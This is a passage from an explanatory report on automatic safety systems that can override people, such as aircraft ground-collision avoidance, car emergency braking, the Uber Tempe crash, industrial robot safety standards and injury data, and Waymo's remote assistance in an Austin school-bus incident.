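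To count an activation as a save, investigators need to show that the aircraft was going to hit the ground and that the pilot would not have recovered in time. The activation alone does not show this, since the pilot might have pulled up a moment later. AFRL calls its saves "confirmed" but does not set out a test for confirming them.

In Ocho's case, the evidence includes video from the cockpit display, the instructor's observations and Ocho's own account. He woke during the recovery and pulled harder than the system, so he could arguably have saved himself. But Auto GCAS acts at about the last moment when a 5 g pull will work. A pilot who started later would have had to pull harder than 5 g, just after waking and while the aircraft still needed rolling upright.

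The overall crash record is more convincing because it does not depend on judging each rescue. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 went more than eight years after installation without one of these crashes. AFRL's Kevin Price says more narrowly that the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's Block 40/50 F-16s. Neither source gives the hours flown, but these crashes used to cause most F-16 deaths, so such a long gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

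### When a car brakes for its driver

Automatic emergency braking gives ordinary motorists a similar backup. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it can brake for a driver who has not reacted or add force when the driver has braked too gently. Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance* that most systems first warn the driver and prepare the brakes.

One common measure of whether a crash is imminent is the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. To stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, a car must start braking when the time to collision is at least

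*v* / 2*a*,

where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. With hard braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared), that is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. Steering around the vehicle takes roughly a second at either speed.

The system can therefore wait to brake in town until the driver has almost no chance of avoiding a collision by steering, but on a motorway it has to brake while an alert driver might still be about to change lanes.

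If engineers set the system to brake on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer hazards but brake more often for signs and bridges. These false alarms can outnumber real emergencies because emergencies are so rare. Suppose a car passes 100 objects a day that could look like a stopped vehicle. If the system mistakes one in 10,000 of them for one, it will brake unnecessarily three or four times a year, while the driver may go for years without needing the system to brake. Ford's demand for near-certainty reduced false alarms, but it helps explain why the Mach-E did not brake in Philadelphia.

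Drivers can usually override the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator hard. UN Regulation No. 152, which applies in Europe, requires carmakers to let drivers interrupt the braking with such a deliberate action. Many cars also let drivers switch the function off beforehand, but few drivers do. Mueller cites a study of more than 2,000 cars at dealerships in 2023, in which 93 per cent had emergency braking on. Among cars that could only warn about leaving the lane, 57 per cent had the warning on. Most drivers apparently find emergency braking tolerable, although some may not know they can turn it off.

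### What happened to rear-end crashes

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched these records with police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023. It found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes, including 2.1 million in crashes relevant to the features under study.

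PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) had no figures for how far each car had driven. Instead, the analysts compared how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle ran into them from behind. The second number stands in for exposure, because a car's own emergency braking should not affect it much. In its simplest form, the calculation is

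effectiveness = 1 − (*H*₁/*S*₁) / (*H*₀/*S*₀),

where *H* is the number of crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead and *S* the number in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The subscript 1 means cars with emergency braking and 0 means cars without it. If cars without it have 100 crashes of each kind, and cars with it have 51 of the first kind for every 100 of the second, the estimated reduction is 49 per cent. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the car's model year.

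| Reduction in crashes where the car hit the vehicle ahead | All models | 2015–2017 models | 2021–2023 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 49.1% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

The "nearly 60%" in PARTS's public summary, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, comes from the 58.5 per cent figure. This figure compares newer cars that have emergency braking with cars that lack it, so it does not measure a fall in injury crashes over time. The "moderate or worse" category is also milder than it sounds, because police had recorded only minor injuries in nearly 90 per cent of these crashes. PARTS describes the improvement from older to newer models in this row as statistically insignificant in its results section but as significant in its discussion.

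The smaller reduction in fatal and serious crashes may reflect high speeds and drunk drivers, which carmakers did not design these systems to handle. Even so, 41.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.2 to 46.9) is a large effect.

The method could hide harm from false braking. If a car brakes for nothing and the vehicle behind runs into it, the calculation counts that crash as exposure, which makes emergency braking look better. This probably does not explain much of the result. If emergency braking made a car 10 per cent more likely to be hit from behind by another vehicle, the true reduction in all crashes would still be about 44 per cent. PARTS also did not know whether emergency braking was switched on in each car, which would tend to make the estimates too low.

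Every car with emergency braking in the study also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit came from drivers who braked after a warning. Mueller cites an earlier IIHS study in which warnings alone cut rear-end crashes by 27 per cent, and warnings with automatic braking cut them by half. Leaving the final decision to a warned driver would thus have lost nearly half of that reduction.

### Pedestrians and the delayed US standard

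Emergency braking has helped pedestrians much less. PARTS found that cars with pedestrian detection had 8.5 per cent fewer injury crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists, and 10 per cent fewer that were fatal or serious, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 17.8 per cent for the latter. An IIHS study that Mueller cites found a 27 per cent reduction in pedestrian crashes, but the systems struggled in the dark. PARTS covers more carmakers, so its lower figure is probably the better guide to the typical car in those years. Newer systems may do better, because Mueller reports that night-time performance has improved since IIHS began testing it in 2022.

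US regulators want carmakers to close this gap. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires emergency braking, pedestrian detection and collision warnings on all new light vehicles. NHTSA issued the standard in 2024 and clarified some of its warning and testing requirements that November in the Federal Register notice *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Emergency braking must activate at speeds up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and, in both daylight and darkness, up to 45 mph for pedestrians.

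On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, although NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. The law firm Nelson Mullins explains in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change, and that a court challenge to the standard is on hold.

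NHTSA says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group finds it odd that the government is also speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which use automatic braking too.

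A delay would postpone improvements to emergency braking at high speed and in the dark, the conditions of both BlueCruise crashes. It would not remove existing systems, which twenty carmakers had already fitted to at least 95 per cent of their lighter vehicles by 2023 under a voluntary agreement. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking, which is sensible because PARTS could not measure it. If the data show that braking at 90 mph would cause many crashes, lowering the maximum speed in that requirement might be better than delaying all the requirements by two more years.

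### Tempe: a test driver as the last safeguard

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo XC90 hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system and put a test driver behind the wheel. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

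The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each switch it discards her earlier movements, so it does not predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an imminent collision, and a one-second delay begins |
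| 0.2 | The delay ends. An alert sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The driver takes hold of the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber had added the one-second delay because its software raised too many false alarms. During the delay, the software could check the hazard again or the driver could take over. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the collision. This was a serious mistake, because a slower impact is much easier to survive. A rough calculation suggests that full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to around 20 mph.

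All of this left the driver as the only real safeguard. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. An attentive driver might well have seen Herzberg earlier and stopped, but Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash and had no adequate way to keep that person attentive.

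Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was evaluating its own product, but even a much less favourable result would have made it hard to justify disabling the system. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's braking on during tests.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but her case is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than the Florida Autopilot case is, because the jury in Florida also made Tesla pay.

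### Who should have the last word

Uber's system nominally gave a human the final say. After detecting the coming collision, its software left a full second for a person to decide, although there was no time to spare. The F-16 system starts the recovery without waiting for the pilot, but a pilot who is awake can still cancel it. A system can therefore act without human approval and still let people override it.

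People who can take back control sometimes choose not to. Garmin's automatic landing system activated in a real emergency for the first time when a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure near Denver. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) reports that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. With mountains below, ice forming and poor visibility, they let the system land the aircraft, although they could have taken back control.

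Overruling an automatic system can also be fatal. In 2002 a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft were converging near the Swiss border. Each had a collision avoidance system that issues instructions to climb or descend, coordinated with the other aircraft. The Russian crew's system instructed them to climb, but they obeyed an air traffic controller who told them to descend, as Bloomberg recounts. The system had better information than the controller. The DHL crew were also descending, as their own system instructed, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

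These cases suggest conditions under which a machine override is compatible with human-centred design. It should act only when a capable person would already have done so, or when no person could act in time. It should do one narrow thing, then hand back control. If its data are unreliable, it should do nothing. The person should be able to cancel it with an obvious action, and its makers should have evidence that it reduces harm in use, after counting any harm from false alarms. Auto GCAS nearly meets all these conditions. So does emergency braking for rear-end crashes, except that data on false braking are missing. MCAS failed several of them, most seriously by continuing to act on bad data.

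The right to cancel protects people from a faulty machine, but it also lets a confused person override one that is working. A disoriented pilot may feel certain that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving, and cancel the recovery that would have saved him. Removing the right to cancel would save that pilot, but it would also prevent another from stopping a dangerous manoeuvre caused by an incorrect terrain map. Designers can only estimate whether people or machines will be wrong more often, and the answer may change as the machines improve.

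Another objection is that drivers may over-rely on the system, looking away more often because they expect the car to brake. For rear-end crashes, the PARTS figures already include this effect, because they reflect how people actually drove with the system, and the benefit is still large. The benefit for pedestrians is less certain, because the measured effect is small enough that a little extra carelessness could cancel it out.

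The most serious limit is that the rule of doing nothing when in doubt relies on a person already being in control. With Auto GCAS, a pilot is normally flying the aircraft, and with emergency braking, a driver is normally driving the car. In a driverless taxi, nobody is there to carry on if the system switches itself off.

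## Industrial robots: protection by distance, force limits and emergency stops

An industrial robot repeats its movements all day with nobody supervising each one. When its data are unreliable, the F-16's collision avoidance system can switch itself off and leave the pilot flying, but a factory robot has nobody ready to take over, so it stops. An arm bolted to the floor seldom hurts anyone when it is still, and stopping it delays only production. Designers can therefore protect workers without relying on anyone's attention, either by stopping the robot before it reaches a person or by making it too weak and slow to injure one.

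### What changed in 2025

For decades, the usual safeguard around an industrial robot was a fence. ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), sets out when a robot can work without one. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it. Part 2 covers the finished application (including the tool, workpiece and program) and the safeguarded "cell" around it. The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition and incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share space with workers.

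ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", reasoning that only an application can be validated as collaborative because the danger depends on what the robot is doing. ISO contrasts a robot handling a large box of paper tissues with one handling a small hot metal bolt. A factory that buys an arm advertised as safe around people still has to assess the job the arm will do.

Roberta Nelson Shea led the work on ISO/TS 15066 and is responsible for product safety at Universal Robots, which makes arms of this kind. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) explains that a robot cell does not need a fence if laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions protect people instead. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions in the robot and the new one requires more than 20, although much of the revision spells out what careful readers had already inferred.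 She expects the old edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027. Van der Hoeven (2025) reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the United States has adopted the new text as R15.06-2025. In Europe, manufacturers can use standards of this kind to show that they meet the EU Machinery Regulation.

The standard applies only to workplaces where public access is excluded or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover the hazards that arise when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

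### Hand guiding and separation

ISO 10218 describes three ways for people and robots to share a workspace. In one of them, hand guiding, a worker moves the robot's arm directly, for example to position a heavy part while the robot carries the weight. The worker typically has to hold a three-position enabling switch, and the robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

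With speed and separation monitoring, the robot works by itself while sensors track how far away people are. If someone comes too close, the safety system triggers a protective stop, which is a halt that a machine's own safety functions trigger. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for the smallest permissible distance:

*S* = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

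Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes at a constant rate, stopping in 0.4 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*h | Distance the person covers before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m |
| *S*r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
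| *S*s | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m |
| *Z*d + *Z*r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.1 m |
| *S* | Total | 1.4 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so it depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. The 1.6 metres per second used here matches the 63 inches per second that American engineers use in most safety-distance calculations. Banner Engineering's *Safety Distance Calculation Safety Solution Guide* (2025) gives a range of up to 100 inches per second, depending on the circumstances. At the top of that range, the robot in the example would need a distance of almost 1.9 metres.

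Designers can shorten the distance by slowing the robot down. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking force, the robot stops in 0.2 seconds and needs only 0.88 metres. It can therefore slow down as someone approaches and keep working longer before it has to stop. Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* describes another option, in which the robot backs away as the person steps forward.

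The calculation is a version of the time budget for human intervention, but a sensor replaces the human steps of noticing and deciding. A distracted worker gets the same protection as an attentive one, which was not true of the BlueCruise drivers. But the calculation needs accurate inputs. A robot takes longer to stop when it moves faster or carries more, and *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* argues that better stopping data from manufacturers would improve the method. Part 1 of ISO 10218 now includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance. The sensors also have to detect a hand as reliably as a whole body.

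### Limits on force and pressure

The remaining method allows contact but prevents it from causing harm. ISO distinguishes transient contact, such as a knock from which the person can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part against something. Trapping is worse because the person cannot move away. ISO/TS 15066 allowed a force of 140 newtons on a trapped hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and twice as much in a transient knock.

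These limits are based on the point at which contact begins to hurt, so they should leave some margin before injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured that point in 100 healthy adults. The volunteers did not represent children or frail people, which is a reason not to apply the limits to those groups.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring:

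*F* = *v*√(*μk*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*h + 1/*m*r

Here *F* is the peak force, *v* is the speed at which the robot and the body part meet, and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The two masses are the effective masses of the body part and the moving part of the robot. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms, *μ* is 8 kilograms and the maximum allowed speed is 0.63 metres per second, less than half of walking pace.

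A force limit slows the robot constantly, whereas separation monitoring lets it move fast until someone approaches. A force limit alone also does not protect people from sharp edges. A force of 140 newtons spread over 50 square centimetres of padding is harmless, but the same force on an edge of 0.1 square centimetres produces 500 times the pressure. Robots therefore have to meet pressure limits too, and engineers have to test the tool and the workpiece along with the arm.

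The new edition requires separation distances to be calculated, but puts the contact limits in an annex for information only. It also creates a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reports that the requirements for these robots' control systems are lower, and expects most industrial robots to fall outside the class.

### What a stop has to do

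An emergency stop is a poor main safeguard because, unlike a protective stop, it needs a person to press it. A robot moving at one metre per second crosses the 1.4 metres in the example in 1.4 seconds, and the person in danger may not be able to reach the button. When a robot arm killed a worker at an American car plant in 1979, the country's first robot-related death, the robot kept working and nobody found him for 30 minutes. Emergency stops are useful as a backup, especially for a colleague who sees something going wrong.

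Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

| Category | What the machine does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | The quickest way to remove power, but the arm may not stop along its planned path |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts power | A more predictable stop that relies on the controls working for a moment longer |
| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps the power on | A quick return to work, but a fault could move the arm again |

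An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a control failure may be the reason someone presses it. A protective stop can be category 2 if a safety function checks that the robot stays still.

An emergency stop must also override every other command. A robot may take instructions from its program, a handheld control panel and other machines on the line. If any of these could cancel the stop, the person pressing the button would need to know what all of them were about to do.

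Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine. It should only allow a restart by a separate, deliberate command, because the person at the panel may not be able to see a colleague crouching behind the robot. An accident in Washington State shows the danger of a machine that starts by itself. A worker was removing debris from a stationary laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him.

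With separation monitoring, the robot can resume automatically once the person has moved far enough away. This seems to break this rule, but it is acceptable if the sensors cover every place where someone could be. If a person can walk past a light curtain and stand undetected inside the cell, the robot should wait until someone has checked that the cell is empty.

A robot arm that has trapped a worker against a post can keep hurting them even after it stops as designed, because its brakes hold it in place when the power goes off. *Robotics*, a page from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, cites the case of a maintenance worker who was pinned by a robot against a steel safety pole. ISO 10218 includes requirements for moving a robot without drive power so that colleagues can free a trapped person.

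### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

When a category 0 stop cuts power to a robot arm, brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so the same stop can make it collapse, possibly onto the person the emergency stop was meant to protect.

If a robot 1.75 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of five degrees, it would hit the floor in little more than a second, with its head moving at about seven metres per second. A real robot would fold at the joints, which might soften the impact or change the direction of the fall.

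A category 1 stop could help by making the robot crouch or sit before the power goes off, but the robot cannot be relied on to do this if its balance software has failed. Leaving the power on is no better if a fault has left the arms swinging. A wider base or four legs makes a fall less likely, and keeping people farther away than the robot is tall makes a fall less dangerous. Stopping a machine removes only the danger from its own movement, so a driverless car that stops in moving traffic has a similar problem.

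Existing standards do not fully cover industrial robots that balance actively. When ISO proposed a new standard, it noted that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and that the standard for service robots does not cover factories. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial robots that keep themselves upright, whether on legs, wheels or anything else. Serbia's standards institute listed it as a working draft in June 2025, and a project to adopt it in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN, Germany's standards body. By June 2026 the standard, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had become a committee draft. It still has to pass further rounds of comment and voting before publication.

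Companies have not waited for the standard before using these robots. ISO said in its proposal that such machines were already in use, and the logistics company GXO began using Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit commercially at a warehouse in Georgia in 2024. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by the robot component seller Novanta, describes humanoid and four-legged robots as moving from laboratories into real-world use. For now, employers who use them have to write their own rules for stopping them safely, or keep people away from them.

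### Where robots kill and injure people

The worst accidents with industrial robots mostly happen when somebody has gone inside the safeguards. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) confirmed 41 deaths by searching a national register of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "autonomous" and reading each description. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The register gives the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

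People do these jobs in a hurry because production has stopped. In one case a worker climbed on top of a robot to look for tools left behind after maintenance, and the moulding machine started its next cycle. A fence protects someone who goes inside it only if opening the gate stops the robot and nobody can restart it until that person is out. Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking it off during such work.

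The search will have missed deaths whose descriptions did not contain its search terms. The number of deaths it found stayed at seven to nine in each five-year period, while annual robot installations in factories worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen substantially, but Layne had no data on how many people in the United States worked near robots, or for how long.

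Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied serious injuries that workers survived, using reports employers had sent to the US regulator. They found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. The researchers call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, because a scanner set up to detect a walking person may miss a hand.

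### Safeguards that slow the work

Workers sometimes bypass safeguards, usually for practical reasons. Germany's accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or some of the time. If people step into a robot's monitored zone 30 times an hour and each entry stops the robot for six seconds, the robot loses 5 per cent of its output. A worker with a quota can avoid that loss by taping over a sensor or leaving a spare key in the gate's interlock.

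Supervisors may tolerate the shortcut while production is on target, and the worker usually isn't hurt, so each uneventful shift makes it look safer. Drivers who nudge the steering wheel to silence an Autopilot reminder are in a similar position. Punishing workers does little to remove the reason for the shortcut. Designers can do more by moving the footpath out of the zone, making the robot slow down before it has to stop, or letting workers clear a jam from outside.

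ISO 10218 has provisions for properly suspending a safeguard. "Muting", for example, automatically switches off a light curtain while a pallet passes through it. The safety system then turns the protection back on, which doesn't happen when someone defeats a safeguard with tape.

### Are collaborative robots more dangerous than fenced ones?

The largest set of robot injury records comes from Ohio, where the state insures about two-thirds of workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. Most were for minor injuries, and 85 per cent led to no more than a week off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58 per cent, overexertion 21 per cent, and falls, slips and trips 11 per cent. Separation distances and force limits do not prevent overexertion injuries such as back strain from loading parts into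 a robot cell.

Three reviewers read the accident descriptions, each one to three sentences long, to confirm that a robot was involved. Two then classified each robot.

| Robot at the time of the accident | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaged | 336 | 31.2% |
| Caged | 150 | 13.9% |
| Not possible to tell | 590 | 54.8% |

The figures do not show that robots without cages are twice as dangerous as those with them. If people spent more than twice as many hours near uncaged robots, those robots would be the safer kind. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injury rates for any kind of robot because they lacked reliable counts of employees. The unclassified claims also outnumber the other two groups combined.

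The study's figure of 76 per cent for claims involving "collaborative" robots is even harder to interpret. The reviewers didn't know the model of robot, so they inferred collaboration from tasks such as assembly, welding and material handling. Manufacturing claims were much more common in 2001 (68) than in 2020 (23), and the arms now sold for work alongside people barely existed in 2001. Most of these injuries probably involved ordinary industrial robots with somebody close by.

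Claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think this may be partly due to better safety standards, which is plausible because the number of robots was growing. Ohio also lost many manufacturing jobs in that time, which would have reduced claims even if robots had become no safer.

A fair comparison would need the injuries and the hours people worked near fenced and unfenced robots doing similar jobs. None of these databases records those hours. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the US occupational safety research institute NIOSH, argues that a standard classification of robot injuries would at least make cases easier to find and monitor.

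### What happens to injuries when robots arrive

Economists have compared injury rates in places with more and fewer robots. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, matched injury records from American workplaces for 2005 to 2011 with estimates of how many robots each local labour market used. For every additional 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, annual injuries fell by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.5 to 1.8. The fall was larger in manufacturing, at 1.75 per 100.

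This is much better evidence than a count of accidents, because it uses injury rates and reflects the injuries avoided when robots did the lifting. It still does not show whether working next to a robot is safe. The researchers knew how exposed each area was to robots, but not which workers had contact with them, and their records came from larger employers in hazardous industries. If robots replaced people in the most dangerous jobs, the injury rate among the remaining workers would fall even if their own jobs became no safer. The displaced workers may have been harmed in other ways. In the same American areas, deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by 10.5 per cent for the same increase in robots. In Germany, where robots caused fewer job losses, the researchers found less disability and no significant effect on mental health.

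*The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) estimates that in the European Union between 2011 and 2019, a 10 per cent increase in robots in a manufacturing sector reduced injuries by 1.96 per cent and deaths by 0.066 per cent. These reductions appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong protections for workers. Reljic's later summary, *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, written for the robot industry's federation, IFR, gives reductions of 3.2 per cent for injuries and 4.3 per cent for deaths. The two sets of figures may refer to different increases in robots, but the effect on deaths is a small fraction of the effect on injuries in the first set and larger than it in the second, so the estimate for deaths is unreliable.

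On worker protection, according to IFR, the benefit was stronger where works councils share in decisions, as in Germany and Austria, and disappeared where employers only have to consult them. This finding rests on comparisons between countries that differ in many ways. Workers who help decide how a robot is installed can point out that it will jam, or that the only route to the parts store runs through its safety zone.

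VoxDev reports that workplace accidents in China fell by around 82 per cent between 2013 and 2019 while the stock of robots grew almost sixfold. The two national trends coincided for six years, but that is weak evidence that one caused the other.

Robots can also affect injury rates without touching anyone. *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries, which cause people to miss work, but 77 per cent more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. On those figures, total injuries would rise if there had initially been more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones.

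The researchers attribute at least part of the increase in minor injuries to the pace of work. The increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) also describes what they found in thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those in robotic warehouses found the work less exhausting because machines did the heavy lifting and covered the long distances. But some had to pick items two to three times as fast as colleagues elsewhere, and the repetition made some of them "zone out". An employer that counted only injuries causing missed workdays would have considered these warehouses a clear success.

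## Waymo in Austin: a remote helper gives the wrong answer

A factory robot that stops can stand idle until somebody clears the fault, but a driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane gets in other people's way. Robotaxi companies therefore employ staff to help their cars remotely. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote helper. The helper gave the wrong answer and the car drove past the bus, but nobody was hurt.

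The car belonged to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The helper was dealing with a stationary car, whereas most of the drivers and pilots in the earlier cases had little time to act.

### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a distant person gives guidance to a driverless vehicle, which still controls its own steering and braking. In remote driving, the person controls the steering and speed directly.

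Seven companies described their arrangements for remote help in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the help Aurora gives its driverless lorries to the advice a dispatcher gives a human driver. If no helper answers, the lorry should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its helpers ("agents") do not watch any particular car. When a car's automated driving system meets something ambiguous, its request goes to a free agent with the right certification. The agent answers, the driving system uses or rejects the answer, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. This takes seconds on average. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime, and Waymo told Markey that the car resolves the vast majority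 of its requests before an agent answers.

This arrangement avoids the main weakness of partial automation, because nobody has to stay alert through long uneventful stretches. But it depends on the car detecting when it needs help. If the software misreads a scene with high confidence, it may not send a request, and then no agent will see the mistake.

Agents at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the car plans to do next. Motional's agents can use the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see into the cabin. For the simplest requests at Waymo, the agent checks whether the car is occupied or clean, while harder requests require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. A Motional car may send its own plan, which the agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

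Agents cannot prevent a collision that is seconds away, and Waymo does not expect them to. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that an agent in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. A remote agent is suited to this kind of work because the car has already stopped and a person can deal with the aftermath.

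Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, also allows remote driving. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Operators can take over only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo's tool is more limited. If a car has stopped on a fast road, a senior agent can make it move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

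### Six vehicles pass a school bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central barrier. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

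The Waymo, an electric Jaguar with nobody inside, was coming the other way and stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. Once it had stopped, the Waymo sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the right-hand eastbound lane. An agent in Novi then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six.

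This case should have been easy in terms of the time available for human intervention. The car was stationary, the scene was well lit, and waiting longer would have delayed the trip by about a minute. The helper's wrong answer still changed the car's correct decision into an illegal one, which is the opposite of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause. TechCrunch's *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior* reported that the final report would take 12 to 24 months from January 2026.

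### An earlier fault in the software

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses for months by then, at first for a different reason. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video of one driving around a stopped bus in September 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

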